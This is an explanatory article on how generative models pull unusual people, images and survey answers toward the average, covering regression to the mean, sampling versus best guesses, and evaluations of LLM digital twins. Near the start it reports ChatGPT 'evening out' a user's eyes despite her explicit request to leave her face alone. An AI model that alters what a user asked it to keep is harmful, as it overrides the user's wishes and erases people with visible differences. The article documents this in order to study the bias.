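# How generative models pull unusual cases toward the average

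## What does it mean for a model to pull an unusual case toward the average?

Generative models produce text, images or code after training on large collections of such material. People use them to finish drafts, retouch photographs, condense documents and predict how somebody will answer a question. In each of these uses, the output can be more ordinary than what it represents. Naomi Bowman, who has sight in one eye, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to blur the background of a picture. *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases* (Rufo, 2025) reports that ChatGPT changed her face and "evened out" her eyes, even when she explained her eye condition and asked it to leave her face alone.

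An *atypical case*, such as Bowman's face, is a person, text, image or program that lies far from what is common in the relevant population. A model *pulls* such a case *toward the average* when its output lies closer to the typical case than the truth does. For a prediction, the truth is what the person actually answers or what happens. For an edit or a summary, it is the material that the user wanted to keep, so a change that the user requested does not count. BBC Wales journalists asked five AI tools to "make this person normal" in pictures of people with a visible difference, a term that covers scars, birthmarks and skin conditions. In the first test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences while Claude and Meta AI refused, as Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reported. Those three edits do not count because the journalists requested them, whereas Bowman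 had asked only for a blurry background.

Some pull is reasonable. *Infilling* means generating the missing or degraded part of an image, text or record from the part that is given. If a torn photograph shows only the left half of a face, a matching right eye is the sensible guess, even though it would be wrong for Bowman. The best guess from imperfect information lies nearer the average than the information alone suggests, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. *Excess pull* is the part that the information given to the model does not justify. If Bowman's photograph showed both eyes clearly, the model had nothing to guess about them, so all of the pull was excess.

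### From probabilities to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some input, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, illustrates this with the opening "The study found that", after which a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and ever smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The program picks one, adds it to the text and calculates again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

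P(reply | input) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × p(token 3 | input, tokens 1 and 2) × …

An image generator likewise defines a probability distribution, over the pictures that could answer a request.

A model can produce an output from the distribution by drawing at random, so that an option with a probability of 45% comes up 45% of the time. It can also make a *point prediction*, a single best guess. For text, the simplest point prediction is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Chat programs often use something in between, drawing at random after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the probabilities.

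How a model turns its probabilities into an answer matters for anything rare. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that always writing a word that has a probability of 0.45 over-represents it. Picking the most probable answer is the right policy only if all wrong answers are equally bad. Suppose 60% of the people who fit some description prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea. A model that has these figures exactly right but always picks the most probable answer will output coffee for everyone. So the pull can come from the probabilities or from the step that turns them into an answer.

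The probabilities come from *likelihood training*, which trains a model to give high probability to the data it is shown. For text, *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) formally describes this as finding the parameters that maximise the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token in the training text. That sum includes the *tail*, the many rare cases that together make up the low-probability part of a distribution.

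A *base model* is a language model that has only had likelihood training on general text. It continues text but does not reliably follow requests. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant by training it on instructions, human preferences or rewards. When people judge pairs of replies for this training, the model learns their preferences, including any *typicality bias*, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text when quality is equal.

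### Five people and three models

Suppose five people have true scores of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and three models predict them. In the table below, the standard deviation measures how widely the scores scatter around their mean. The *spread ratio* is the standard deviation of a model's answers across cases divided by the standard deviation of the real answers. The correlation measures whether people with higher true scores also get higher predictions, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

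| | Truth | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 44 | 60 | 50 |
| Person 2 | 40 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Person 4 | 60 | 52 | 80 | 50 |
| Person 5 | 80 | 56 | 40 | 50 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Spread ratio | | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with truth | | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Average error | | 12.8 | 24 | 16 |

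All three models get the average right. Only Model B also gets the distribution right, because it predicts the same five numbers that occur in reality. But it assigns them to the wrong people, so its predictions are useless for individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) defines these three levels of accuracy for surveys and shows how to separate them. Shuffling a model's predictions across people preserves their mean and spread but destroys *individual fidelity*, which is how well the predictions track the way each person departs from the average.

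Model A's only error is the pull toward the average. It ranks everyone correctly but places each person at a fifth of their real distance from the middle. Anyone who knew that factor could multiply the distances by five and recover every true score. Model C needs no correction, but this kind of correction isn't possible for Model B.

A model can reproduce the spread of a population and still pull its most unusual members toward the average. Model B has a spread ratio of exactly 1, but it predicts 60 for the person at 20 and 40 for the person at 80. Both predictions are 10 points from the average, while the true values are 30 points away. The overall spread stays the same because the predictions for the people at 40 and 60 move outwards.

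The average error is misleading in a different way. Model C, which uses no information about anyone, beats Model B by 8 points and trails Model A by only about 3. A constant guess does well whenever most people are near the middle, so a low error on its own is poor evidence that a model can tell people apart. This is easy to overlook. Ahn and colleagues found that 35 of 52 papers that applied simulated respondents had tested only the average.

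The two bad models can differ because of how the output is chosen. A program that has information about the population but nothing more about the five people will produce Model C if it gives its best guess each time, and something like Model B if it draws at random. Neither method makes up for the missing information about each person.

### Repetition, prejudice, ignorance and stereotyping

A chatbot asked many times for a random number will tend to give 7 or 42 too often. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) documents this kind of bias in Gemini and Qwen3 models, along with a bias toward values in the middle of the range. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), more than 94% of calls produced the same option when every option should have been equally likely. This is *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's output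 on a few answers when many are plausible. Mode collapse concerns many outputs for one input, whereas the pull toward the average concerns how the outputs for different cases compare with the truth about each. A model that answers 20 every time somebody asks about Person 1 repeats itself completely but has no pull. The two problems overlap when an input leaves a lot unspecified, because a model that fills every gap with its most common answer will fill it the same way for everyone.

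Prejudice against a group shifts its members' scores in one direction, while a pull toward the average raises low scores and lowers high ones. A model that takes ten points off every member of a group treats them all worse but preserves the differences among them. Model A adds 24 points to the lowest scorer and takes 24 from the highest, so if the scores decided who got a loan, the lowest scorer would benefit. The pull can still affect one group more than others if its members are far from the average more often. This can happen without any prejudice against the group in the model or its training data.

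Ignorance is harder to separate from the pull toward the average. A model that has never seen an obscure composer's birthplace may well answer "Vienna". That is a pull toward the common answer, but it may also be a fair guess if the model has to answer. The obvious test is to supply the birthplace and see whether the output matches it.

Jessica Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer who was born without her left arm, in effect ran this test on ChatGPT. *When AI Erased My Disability* describes how the program gave her two arms, even when her prompts explicitly mentioned her disability. Missing information about her therefore doesn't explain the error. The program may have been unable to draw what she described because its training data included few such arms. When she asked, it replied that it had too little data, though a chatbot's explanation of its own failures is weak evidence. Rufo reported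 that the request worked when Smith tried again in October 2025, and OpenAI said it had recently improved its image model. The earlier pictures could therefore have resulted from either a lack of skill or an excessive pull toward the average. Bowman's case is a little clearer because her eyes did not need to be redrawn.

Stereotyping is the most closely related effect, because it is a pull toward a subgroup's average. Suppose that the people with scores of 20, 40 and 60 live in the country and those with 50 and 80 live in a city. The group averages are 40 and 65, so a model that looks only at where people live will predict 40 for the first three and 65 for the other two. The model reproduces the real difference between the group averages exactly, but it lowers the country dweller with 60 to 40 and moves the city dweller with 50, the overall average, *away* from that average to 65. The spread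 ratio is about 0.6, three times that of Model A, so the output looks more varied, even though everyone within a group gets the same prediction.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists stereotyping and "insufficient individuation" as separate distortions in digital twins, which are language models that imitate particular people. A simulation can also exaggerate the gap between groups. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical city where a simulation shows conservative residents uniformly preferring paper applications. Planners then cut back digital outreach to conservatives, which hurts those who would rather apply online.

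*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes an experiment that shows the pull toward a subgroup. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, wrote short love stories about a nurse, and three other models judged the results. When the story began "At the altar, the nurse and", the nurse was a woman in 92% of the judges' verdicts and a man in 2%. When it began with "the nurse and his partner", which indicates a male nurse, the nurse was still a woman in 12% of verdicts, in some stories because the text introduced a new man and turned the nurse into a woman he had met. The word "his" also raised the share of same-sex couples from 3% to 20%, while with "her partner" it was below 1%. Stories that kept the nurse male thus tended toward a second stereotype, one about male nurses.

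### Which average, and whose?

The "average" can mean the mean or the most common value. The mean number of arms per person is slightly below two, which no individual has, and Smith's pictures moved toward the most common value instead. The two values are often close for test scores, but they can be far apart for incomes and other quantities with a few very large values. Rios-Sialer treats the mean, the median and the most common value as different definitions of "normal", and chooses the mean largely because it is easy to estimate.

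Sometimes a model's answers gather at several common values. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4's answers peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but the numbers in between turned up far less often than among people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) discusses this result and uses the phrase "average persona", which is slightly inaccurate here because the guesses clustered at three popular numbers, not around one mean.

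The target may be an ideal rather than a statistic. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) compared the values a model gave as the average, the ideal, and a sample for the same category. The sample often drifted from the average toward the ideal. For hours of exercise per week, that would mean an answer healthier than most people's habits. Bowman's evened-out eyes could reflect a pull toward either the average or the ideal, since matching eyes are common and many portrait retouchers aim for them. For a group, the target may be a stereotype that matches neither the group's mean nor its most common member.

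Whether a case is unusual also depends on the population it is compared with. Smith's arm is rare among all people but much less remarkable among Paralympic swimmers. A male nurse is unusual among nurses, but once a story has used "his" for the nurse, a male nurse is the expected character. The population in the training data may also differ from the one a user has in mind, so a phrase that everyone in one town uses may be rare in the data. Barolo notes that patterns over-represented in the data become over-represented in the output.

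The unusual case can also be a country with unusual norms, and the pull toward the average then makes countries look more alike than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tests how much societies differ in what they consider acceptable, using 150 scenarios made up of 15 behaviours, each in ten situations. Variation within a country is a separate matter, since a model could get the difference between Japan and Brazil right and still give every Brazilian the same opinion.

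## When is a guess near the average the best available guess?

Regression to the mean is stronger when the evidence about a person depends more on luck. Statisticians can calculate how far even the best possible guesser would shift a guess toward the average.

### Galton's tall parents

The English scientist Francis Galton first noticed the effect in the 1870s, when he and his friends grew plants from seeds of different sizes. Large seeds tended to produce smaller seeds, and very small seeds produced larger ones. He then looked for the same pattern in people. His *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compares the heights of 928 adults with those of their parents, 205 couples. Galton multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The children's heights deviated from the average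 of 68¼ inches only two-thirds as much as the mid-parent heights did, so a couple three inches above average could expect children about two inches above it.

Galton attributed this to ancestry. He argued that a child inherits something from remote ancestors as well as from parents, and that remote ancestors, who are average as a group, dilute the parents' contribution. But his own table also showed that a man's mid-parent deviated from the average only a third as much as the man did. (The fraction is smaller in this direction because a mid-parent, as an average of two people, varies less than one person.) Dilution by ancestors cannot explain why tall people have parents shorter than themselves. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls this a point about statistics, not genetics. An exceptionally tall person is usually the result of many separate influences that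 happened to add up, and they are unlikely to have added up equally well for a parent or child.

Regression to the mean does not make a population more average over time. Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between. The 285 people with high readings on the first occasion averaged more than 2 mmHg lower on the second, a drop that could be mistaken for the effect of a drug. Yet the readings of all 1,000 people were about as widely spread as before, because other people's readings had risen. The best predictions of real values are less spread out than the values themselves.

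### The formula

Suppose that a test score x is the sum of a person's true score and some random noise, such as luck on the day, and that m is the average score in the population. Then

best guess = m + k(x − m), where k = true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Psychologists call k the reliability of the test. With no noise, k is 1 and the best guess is the observed score. If the score is nothing but noise, k is 0 and the best guess is the average for everyone. "Best" means that the guess has the lowest average squared error of any straight-line rule. If true scores and noise both follow a bell curve, no other rule of any kind does better. In *Bias and precision in true-score estimation*, van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026) call this rule Kelley's method and compare it with taking each score at face value.

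Suppose a test has a mean of 100, and true scores and noise each have a standard deviation of 15. Both variances are then 225, so k is 225/(225 + 225), or 0.5. For somebody who scores 140, the best guess at the true score is 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 120.

The 20-point drop is reasonable because a score of 140 is more likely to come from a true score of 120 and 20 points of good luck than from a true score of 140 and no luck. On a bell curve, people with a true score of 120 are about 14 times as common as people with a true score of 140, while 20 points of good luck are about 0.4 times as likely as none. Multiplying the two makes 120 roughly six times as likely as 140. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* explains that people with above-average scores are generally more likely to have had good luck.

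In this example, the standard deviation is 21.2 for the observed scores, 15 for the true scores and 10.6 for the best guesses. Even the best possible guesser would therefore have a spread ratio of about 0.71 (10.6 divided by 15), so a ratio below 1 is not in itself a defect.

The formula doesn't specify which group's average to use for m. As van der Ark and colleagues point out, two people with the same score on the same test can get different estimates if the testers compare them with different groups. If the person who scored 140 belongs to a group that averages 120, and the spreads are the same as before, the best guess rises from 120 to 130.

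### Who loses from the best guess?

Among people who score 140, the average true score is 120, so a guess of 120 is right on average. People whose *true* score is 140 have observed scores that average 140, so the best guesses for them average 120, which is 20 points too low. The best guess is therefore unbiased among people with the same observed score but biased among people with the same true score, and the bias grows with the true score's distance from the average.

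In this example, the formula still has a smaller typical error (the square root of the average squared error) than the raw score for everyone whose true score is within 26 points of the mean, about 92% of people. The raw score is more accurate for the other 8%. For somebody with a true score of 140, the typical error is 15 points with the raw score and 21 with the formula.

Van der Ark and colleagues found the same division in their simulations. On a 12-question test with a reliability of 0.6, the estimates were about 1.5 points too high for people with a true score of 2.2 and about 1.5 points too low for people with a true score of 9.8. Testing 2,000 people instead of 200 made almost no difference, because a larger sample improves the estimates of m and k but adds no information about each person.

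Van der Ark and colleagues say there is no general answer to whether the gain for most people outweighs the loss for a few, because it can depend on the context and on where a cut-off lies. Suppose a programme is meant for people with a true score of at least 130. If it admits everyone with a raw score of at least 130, an applicant whose true score is 140 has a 75% chance of getting in, but more than two-thirds of those admitted will have true scores below 130. If it instead requires a best guess of at least 130, which takes a raw score of at least 160, the same applicant's chance falls to 9%.

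### A best guess or a random draw?

After seeing a score of 140, a statistician can describe the plausible true scores as a bell curve centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 10.6. The best guess is the centre, 120. A random draw from the curve might be 112 for one person with that score and 131 for another. If everyone in the population is given a random draw from the curve for their own score, the draws have a standard deviation of 15, the same as the true scores.

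But the draws are worse guesses. True values have a variance of 112.5 around the best guess, and a random draw adds the same amount again, so the expected squared error doubles to 225. In this example, ignoring the test and guessing 100 for everyone gives the same expected error.

In 1984, the statistician Thomas Louis showed that best guesses vary too little as a group, even when each is the best for its own case. As a compromise, he proposed stretching them away from the mean until their spread is right. Statistical software still includes such corrections. Lockwood's documentation for *triple_goal*, a function that estimates values for groups, lists two alongside the ordinary best guesses. The table compares the options for the test above.

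| | Raw score | Best guess | Stretched best guess | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for an observed score of 140 | 140 | 120 | 128 | varies around 120 |
| Standard deviation across people (truth: 15) | 21.2 | 10.6 | 15 | 15 |
| Average squared error | 225 | 112.5 | 132 | 225 |
| Average answer for people with a true score of 140 | 140 | 120 | 128 | 120 |

Stretching restores the spread with a much smaller loss of accuracy than drawing at random. The bottom row matters most for unusual people. Random draws give the population the right spread, but someone with a true score of 140 still gets 120 on average. The extreme answers mostly go to the wrong people, as Model B's did.

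Survey researchers face this choice when respondents skip a question. *Mean imputation* fills each gap with the average answer. If a random fifth of respondents leave out their income, the completed data will have only four-fifths of the real variance. *Multiple imputation*, which Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s and 1980s, fills each gap several times with random draws. The researcher analyses each completed dataset and combines the results. A drawn income is a poor guess about the person who skipped the question, but the survey's averages, spreads and margins of error come out about right if the model behind the draws is sound. Random draws are therefore better for describing a population, though a single best guess is still better for estimating one person's income.

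### ChatGPT's predictions of 6,041 incomes

The same choice arises whenever a language model predicts a number. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans in a long-running survey. The shortest prompts gave only each person's age, race and gender. A second set added occupation, and a third also included income in five earlier years between 1994 and 2002.

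Given only age, race and gender, ChatGPT predicted essentially the same income, close to the mean, for people who shared those characteristics, and its predictions varied much less than real incomes. The predictions varied more as the prompts became more detailed, but they regressed somewhat toward the mean even when ChatGPT had people's earlier incomes. Xie and Xie saw a similar pattern when ChatGPT wrote scientific abstracts.

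ChatGPT may not have done anything wrong here. Everyone in this survey was between 14 and 22 years old in 1979, so even age is little help in predicting their incomes in 2004. A surgeon and a janitor can both be 42-year-old white men, and a program that knows nothing else about them should give the same best guess for both. A good statistician who knew only age, race and sex would also have made predictions that fell in a narrow range. Xie and Xie compared ChatGPT's predictions with real incomes but not with a statistician's predictions, so their experiment can't show how much of the narrowing was unwarranted.

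### Is narrowing inevitable?

Xie and Xie make the stronger claim that narrowing is inevitable because of how generative models work. They argue that people differ in endless ways, while a model has a finite number of parameters (the numbers set during training), so it has to treat similar people alike and lose whatever else distinguishes them. Common settings, such as a low temperature, then narrow the output further. The peer-reviewed version, *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026), still describes the models as "inherently prone" to the effect but attributes it to finite training data instead of finite parameters.

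A model can reasonably be expected to treat similar people alike. This limits how well it can tell them apart, but not how widely its answers vary. A bell curve, for example, has only two parameters, yet draws from it can land at any distance from the mean. Limited capacity or data may well make a model lose some rare details, but it should reduce the accuracy of answers about individuals before it reduces their spread. Developers can also increase the spread by raising the sampling temperature. Whether likelihood training itself narrows the probabilities is a separate question, and some researchers dispute that it must.

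Xie and Xie also use the *law of total variance* to explain why the spread grew with more information. The law splits the variance of any quantity Y into two parts, given some information C about each case:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)]

The first part is the variance of the group averages, where each group consists of the people with the same C. The other part is the average variance within those groups. In Galton's height data, half of the population was within 1.7 inches of the average. By his figures, half of the predictions from mid-parents would be within about 0.8 inches of that average, and half of the children of similar mid-parents were within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. For bell curves these distances are proportional to standard deviations, so the squares of the two smaller distances should add up to the square of the largest, and they do: 0.8² + 1.5² =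 1.7².

Sorting the same people into finer groups doesn't change how much they differ from each other, so any increase in the variance between groups is matched by an equal decrease in the variance within them. The total variance therefore stays the same for a program that draws at random from well-founded probabilities. In the test with a mean of 100, the total is the same whether the program sees no score, one score, or two scores with independent noise. Xie and Xie say that more detailed information raises the variance between groups a lot and lowers the variance within them only a little, so the total tends to rise, but this can't be right for such a program.

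| What the program knows | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0 | 225 | 225 |
| One test score | 112.5 | 112.5 | 225 |
| Two test scores | 150 | 75 | 225 |

As more information becomes available, the variance of random draws stays at the total, 225, while the variance of best guesses rises from 0 to 150 because they vary only between groups. ChatGPT's answers spread out as it got more information, which suggests that they were point predictions, or at least draws that were too narrow to begin with.

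The one exception is a model that underestimates how varied people's occupations or past incomes are. The detailed prompts will then contain more variety than the model's probabilities allowed for, and the spread can grow even with proper random draws. But Xie and Xie describe the answers to the shortest prompts as "mean-centered", which makes point predictions the more likely explanation. Their advice to give a model more specific information is sound under either explanation because it improves the guess about each person, even though it isn't needed to restore the spread.

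### How to recognise excess pull

A model shows excess pull if its answer is closer to the typical case than the best prediction from the same information. For a test score of 140, the best prediction is 120. A model that answers 110 has pulled its estimate 30 points below the observed score, of which 20 are justified and 10 are excess. For a clearly visible eye in a photo like Bowman's, k is 1, so no pull is justified.

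Researchers can check this without knowing k, provided that they have the true values. They can collect all the people for whom the model answered 110 and average their true scores. If the model's answers were best guesses, the result would be 110. If it is 120, the model has pulled too hard. (Below the mean, the sign of excess pull is a true average *lower* than the answer.)

They can also compare errors. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) separates the error that nobody could avoid with the given information from the error that is due to the model, and proposes this measure:

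completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

If the baseline answers 100 for everyone, its average squared error in the example is 225, and the lowest achievable error is 112.5. A model that always moves only a quarter of the way from the mean to the observed score, and so answers 110 for a score of 140, has an error of about 141 and a completeness of 0.75. Random draws score 0, although they have no excess pull. Completeness measures how much of the possible improvement over the baseline a model achieves, and the check on true averages is needed to tell whether excess pull explains the shortfall.

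Researchers rarely know the lowest achievable error in advance. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests estimating it, given enough data, by averaging the outcomes of everyone with identical inputs. If there isn't enough data, researchers have to use a good statistical model as the benchmark instead. If a language model pulls its predictions toward the average more strongly than the statistical model does, and is less accurate, it is probably pulling them too far.

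*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with an ordinary regression, using survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The language models, all small or old by now, predicted each person's life satisfaction from facts such as income, health and country. They missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while the regression missed by 1.37. Every method did worst for the least satisfied people. Part of that error comes from a justified pull toward the average, since no list of facts fully explains why somebody is miserable.

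The differences between countries are better evidence that the models pull predictions too far toward the average. After Pataranutaporn and colleagues accounted for income, health and other individual facts, the real country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. In the models' predictions, they typically lay between −0.5 and +0.5, and Llama's were within 0.2 of zero. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are much more satisfied than their circumstances suggest, but the models' predicted effects for these countries were near or below zero. The prompts named the country, so the models had this information but gave it too little weight. They also understated the effect of income but overstated the harm from unemployment and poor health, so a single shrinkage factor wouldn't describe their errors.

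The comparison is arguably unfair. The regression and the language models had the same facts about each person, but the regression had also learned how those facts relate to life satisfaction from the survey answers of other people in the same countries. The language models had only their general training. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures this difference by counting how many real cases a machine-learning program needs before it predicts as well as a language model that has seen none of them. In a large American household survey, the program needed data on about 600 people to match the language model on home ownership, but only about 20 to match it on hourly wages. A weak guess about wages may therefore be the best the language model can do with what it has learned, and still be much worse than what an employer could predict from a few hundred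 payroll records.

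## How well do language models predict what a particular person will say?

A model given only a person's age, race and sex has little basis for a specific guess about what that person will say. Researchers have therefore built digital twins from people's own responses, as Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) describe in *Synthetic Personalities*. Start-ups already sell these twins as stand-ins for survey respondents.

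### The 85% result

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. A language model used each transcript to predict how the interviewee would answer the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American attitudes. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

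The 85% score compares the twins' accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks, twins that score 85% got 68% of the answers right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes this point and reports that twins given only demographic facts scored about 70%, so the interviews added about 15 points. Human–AI Coevolution's entry on the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, lists slightly different figures: 83% for interviews, 82% for survey answers and 86% for both together. If those figures are right, a long questionnaire works about as well as a long conversation.

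Park and colleagues did not report how well a program would do if it ignored the person. On a question where 68% of people give the same answer, a program that always gives that answer is right 68% of the time. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than later researchers found, but Peng and colleagues point out that these correlations were calculated across each person's questions. Such a correlation will be high for any program that gives the typical response to each statement. The 15-point gain from the interviews is some evidence that the twins captured differences between people, but the 85% on its own is not.

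### Splitting an answer into its parts

To measure this directly, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. They then split the deviation into a part that lasts and a part that doesn't.

Suppose people rate statements from 0 to 100, and one statement has an average rating of 60. A woman rates it 85, and four weeks later she rates it 75. If she also tends to rate everything about 5 points higher than other people do, her two answers might break down like this:

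85 = 60 (question average) + 5 (general tendency) + 15 (opinion on this question) + 5 (noise)

75 = 60 (question average) + 5 (general tendency) + 15 (opinion on this question) − 5 (noise)

The general tendency and the question-specific opinion together form her *stable* deviation, because they affect both answers. Noise is whatever changes between the two occasions, such as her mood. Two answers from one person aren't enough to separate the stable deviation from the noise, but answers from thousands of people are enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from each.

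The repeated answers came from *Twin-2K-500*, for which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions in four waves, repeating some of them in the last wave. Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 questions that people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had predicted each person's answers from other parts of their record, which did not include their earlier answers to those 49 questions.

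| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance | Recovered by the person's own earlier answers | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Question-specific opinion | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The two stable parts make up 61.2% of the variance, which is the most that any predictor could explain. The model's predictions explained only 5.3%, and noise alone can't account for that gap. Most of the stable variance is specific to the question. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. A personality profile may show that this person tends to give high ratings, but it is unlikely to include their opinion of cilantro.

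Even a person's own earlier answer recovers only 58% of the question-specific part, because that answer contains noise too. In the formula for regression to the mean, k is 0.61 here, so someone who was 30 points above the average the first time will, on average, be about 18 points above it the second time. But a twin is supposed to answer questions the person hasn't been asked yet, so there is no earlier answer to use.

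The model did much better on questions about whether people supported particular policies than on other questions. It recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of stable, question-specific variance on ten policy questions, but only 0.4 of 49.7 on 29 other questions. The records include people's party and ideology, which probably explains much of the success with policies. Ahn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the records lacked relevant information for the other questions or the model failed to use it.

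### Losing to the average

Ahn and colleagues also compared published predictions for four datasets with a crude baseline, which uses the other participants' average answer as the prediction for each person. The baseline was more accurate in all four.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the question average | Deviations explained | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up to Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
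| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | Qwen2.5-14B, trained on other experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 0.49 |
| 2016 US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 0.99 |

Accuracy here is roughly 100 minus the average distance between prediction and answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the baseline requires real people's answers to the same question. A model can also score below the baseline because it gets the average answer wrong, which is a separate error from failing to tell individuals apart. In the follow-up study, GPT-4.1's average prediction for a question differed from the real average by a mean of 8.6 points.

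The share of deviations explained is better evidence. Ahn and colleagues calculated it as a squared correlation, after subtracting each question's real average from both the prediction and the answer. This measure doesn't penalise a narrow spread, so Model A in the example with five people would score 100%. The low scores therefore mean that the models mostly fail to predict who deviates from the average, or in which direction. Misjudged averages also lower the score, but only slightly. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted GPT-4.1's own averages from its predictions instead, the share rose from 4.4% to 5.7%.

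The twins' predictions do contain a little real information about each person. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, they never explained more than 0.04% of the deviations. GPT-4.1 also did better with more information, explaining 0.1% of the deviations when given nothing about the person, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. None of these models is current, so today's best may do better.

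### Two verdicts on the same twins

Toubia and colleagues thought their twins were promising. The twins were 72% accurate, which is 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. Peng and colleagues, whose team includes four of the six people behind Twin-2K-500, then invited the same participants to 19 new studies on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The twins did poorly in these studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

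The two teams used different scores. The first used accuracy, on which a constant guess can do well, as Model C did. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, while guessing the average answer to each question reached 92.6%. Peng and colleagues instead calculated a correlation across people for each question, which gives no credit to a program that predicts the same answer for everyone.

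Peng and colleagues' accuracy figures would have looked respectable too. The full twins scored 0.748, but twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlations, in the same order, were 0.20, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.00.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with an example. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given their full records might answer 3 and 5. Each prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

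The new questions could also have been harder, because the first evaluation used well-known experiments that the model may have seen in training. This probably matters less, because the twins were about equally weak on both datasets by Ahn and colleagues' measure, explaining 5.3% of the deviations in the first and 4.4% in the second.

### Did the records justify the pull?

Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and concluded that the twins' answers are pulled too far toward the underlying model's defaults. They also reported that the full twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no information about the person (average distance 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real people's answers (0.252).

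Neither fact shows an excessive pull toward the average, because best guesses from weak information would look the same. A better test is to compare the twins with a statistical model that has the same records. Ahn and colleagues used a ridge regression, which predicts an outcome from many variables and limits their weights to avoid fitting chance patterns. It explained 15.4% of the deviations in Twin-2K-500, while the language model explained 5.3%. In the follow-up study, the figures were 9.0% and 4.4%. The records therefore contain usable information about people that the language model's answers don't reflect.

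But the regression, like the one that predicted life satisfaction, had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question. Ahn and colleagues present it as a reference point, not a fair competitor. It may well predict more than anyone could from the records alone.

Even against this demanding benchmark, the language model's answers weren't too close together. For the best straight-line guess, the spread ratio equals the correlation with the truth. (In the example with test scores, both are 0.71.) Explaining 15.4% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.39, so well-judged predictions from the regression would have a spread ratio of about 0.39. The language model's correlation was only 0.23, yet its spread ratio was 0.58. Its answers varied *more* than its knowledge of people warranted. On these figures, somebody whom the model places 10 points above the average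 is really only about 4 points above it, and with an excess pull the real figure would be higher than 10. (This is a rough calculation, because the correlation pools all the questions and the spread ratio is the median question's.)

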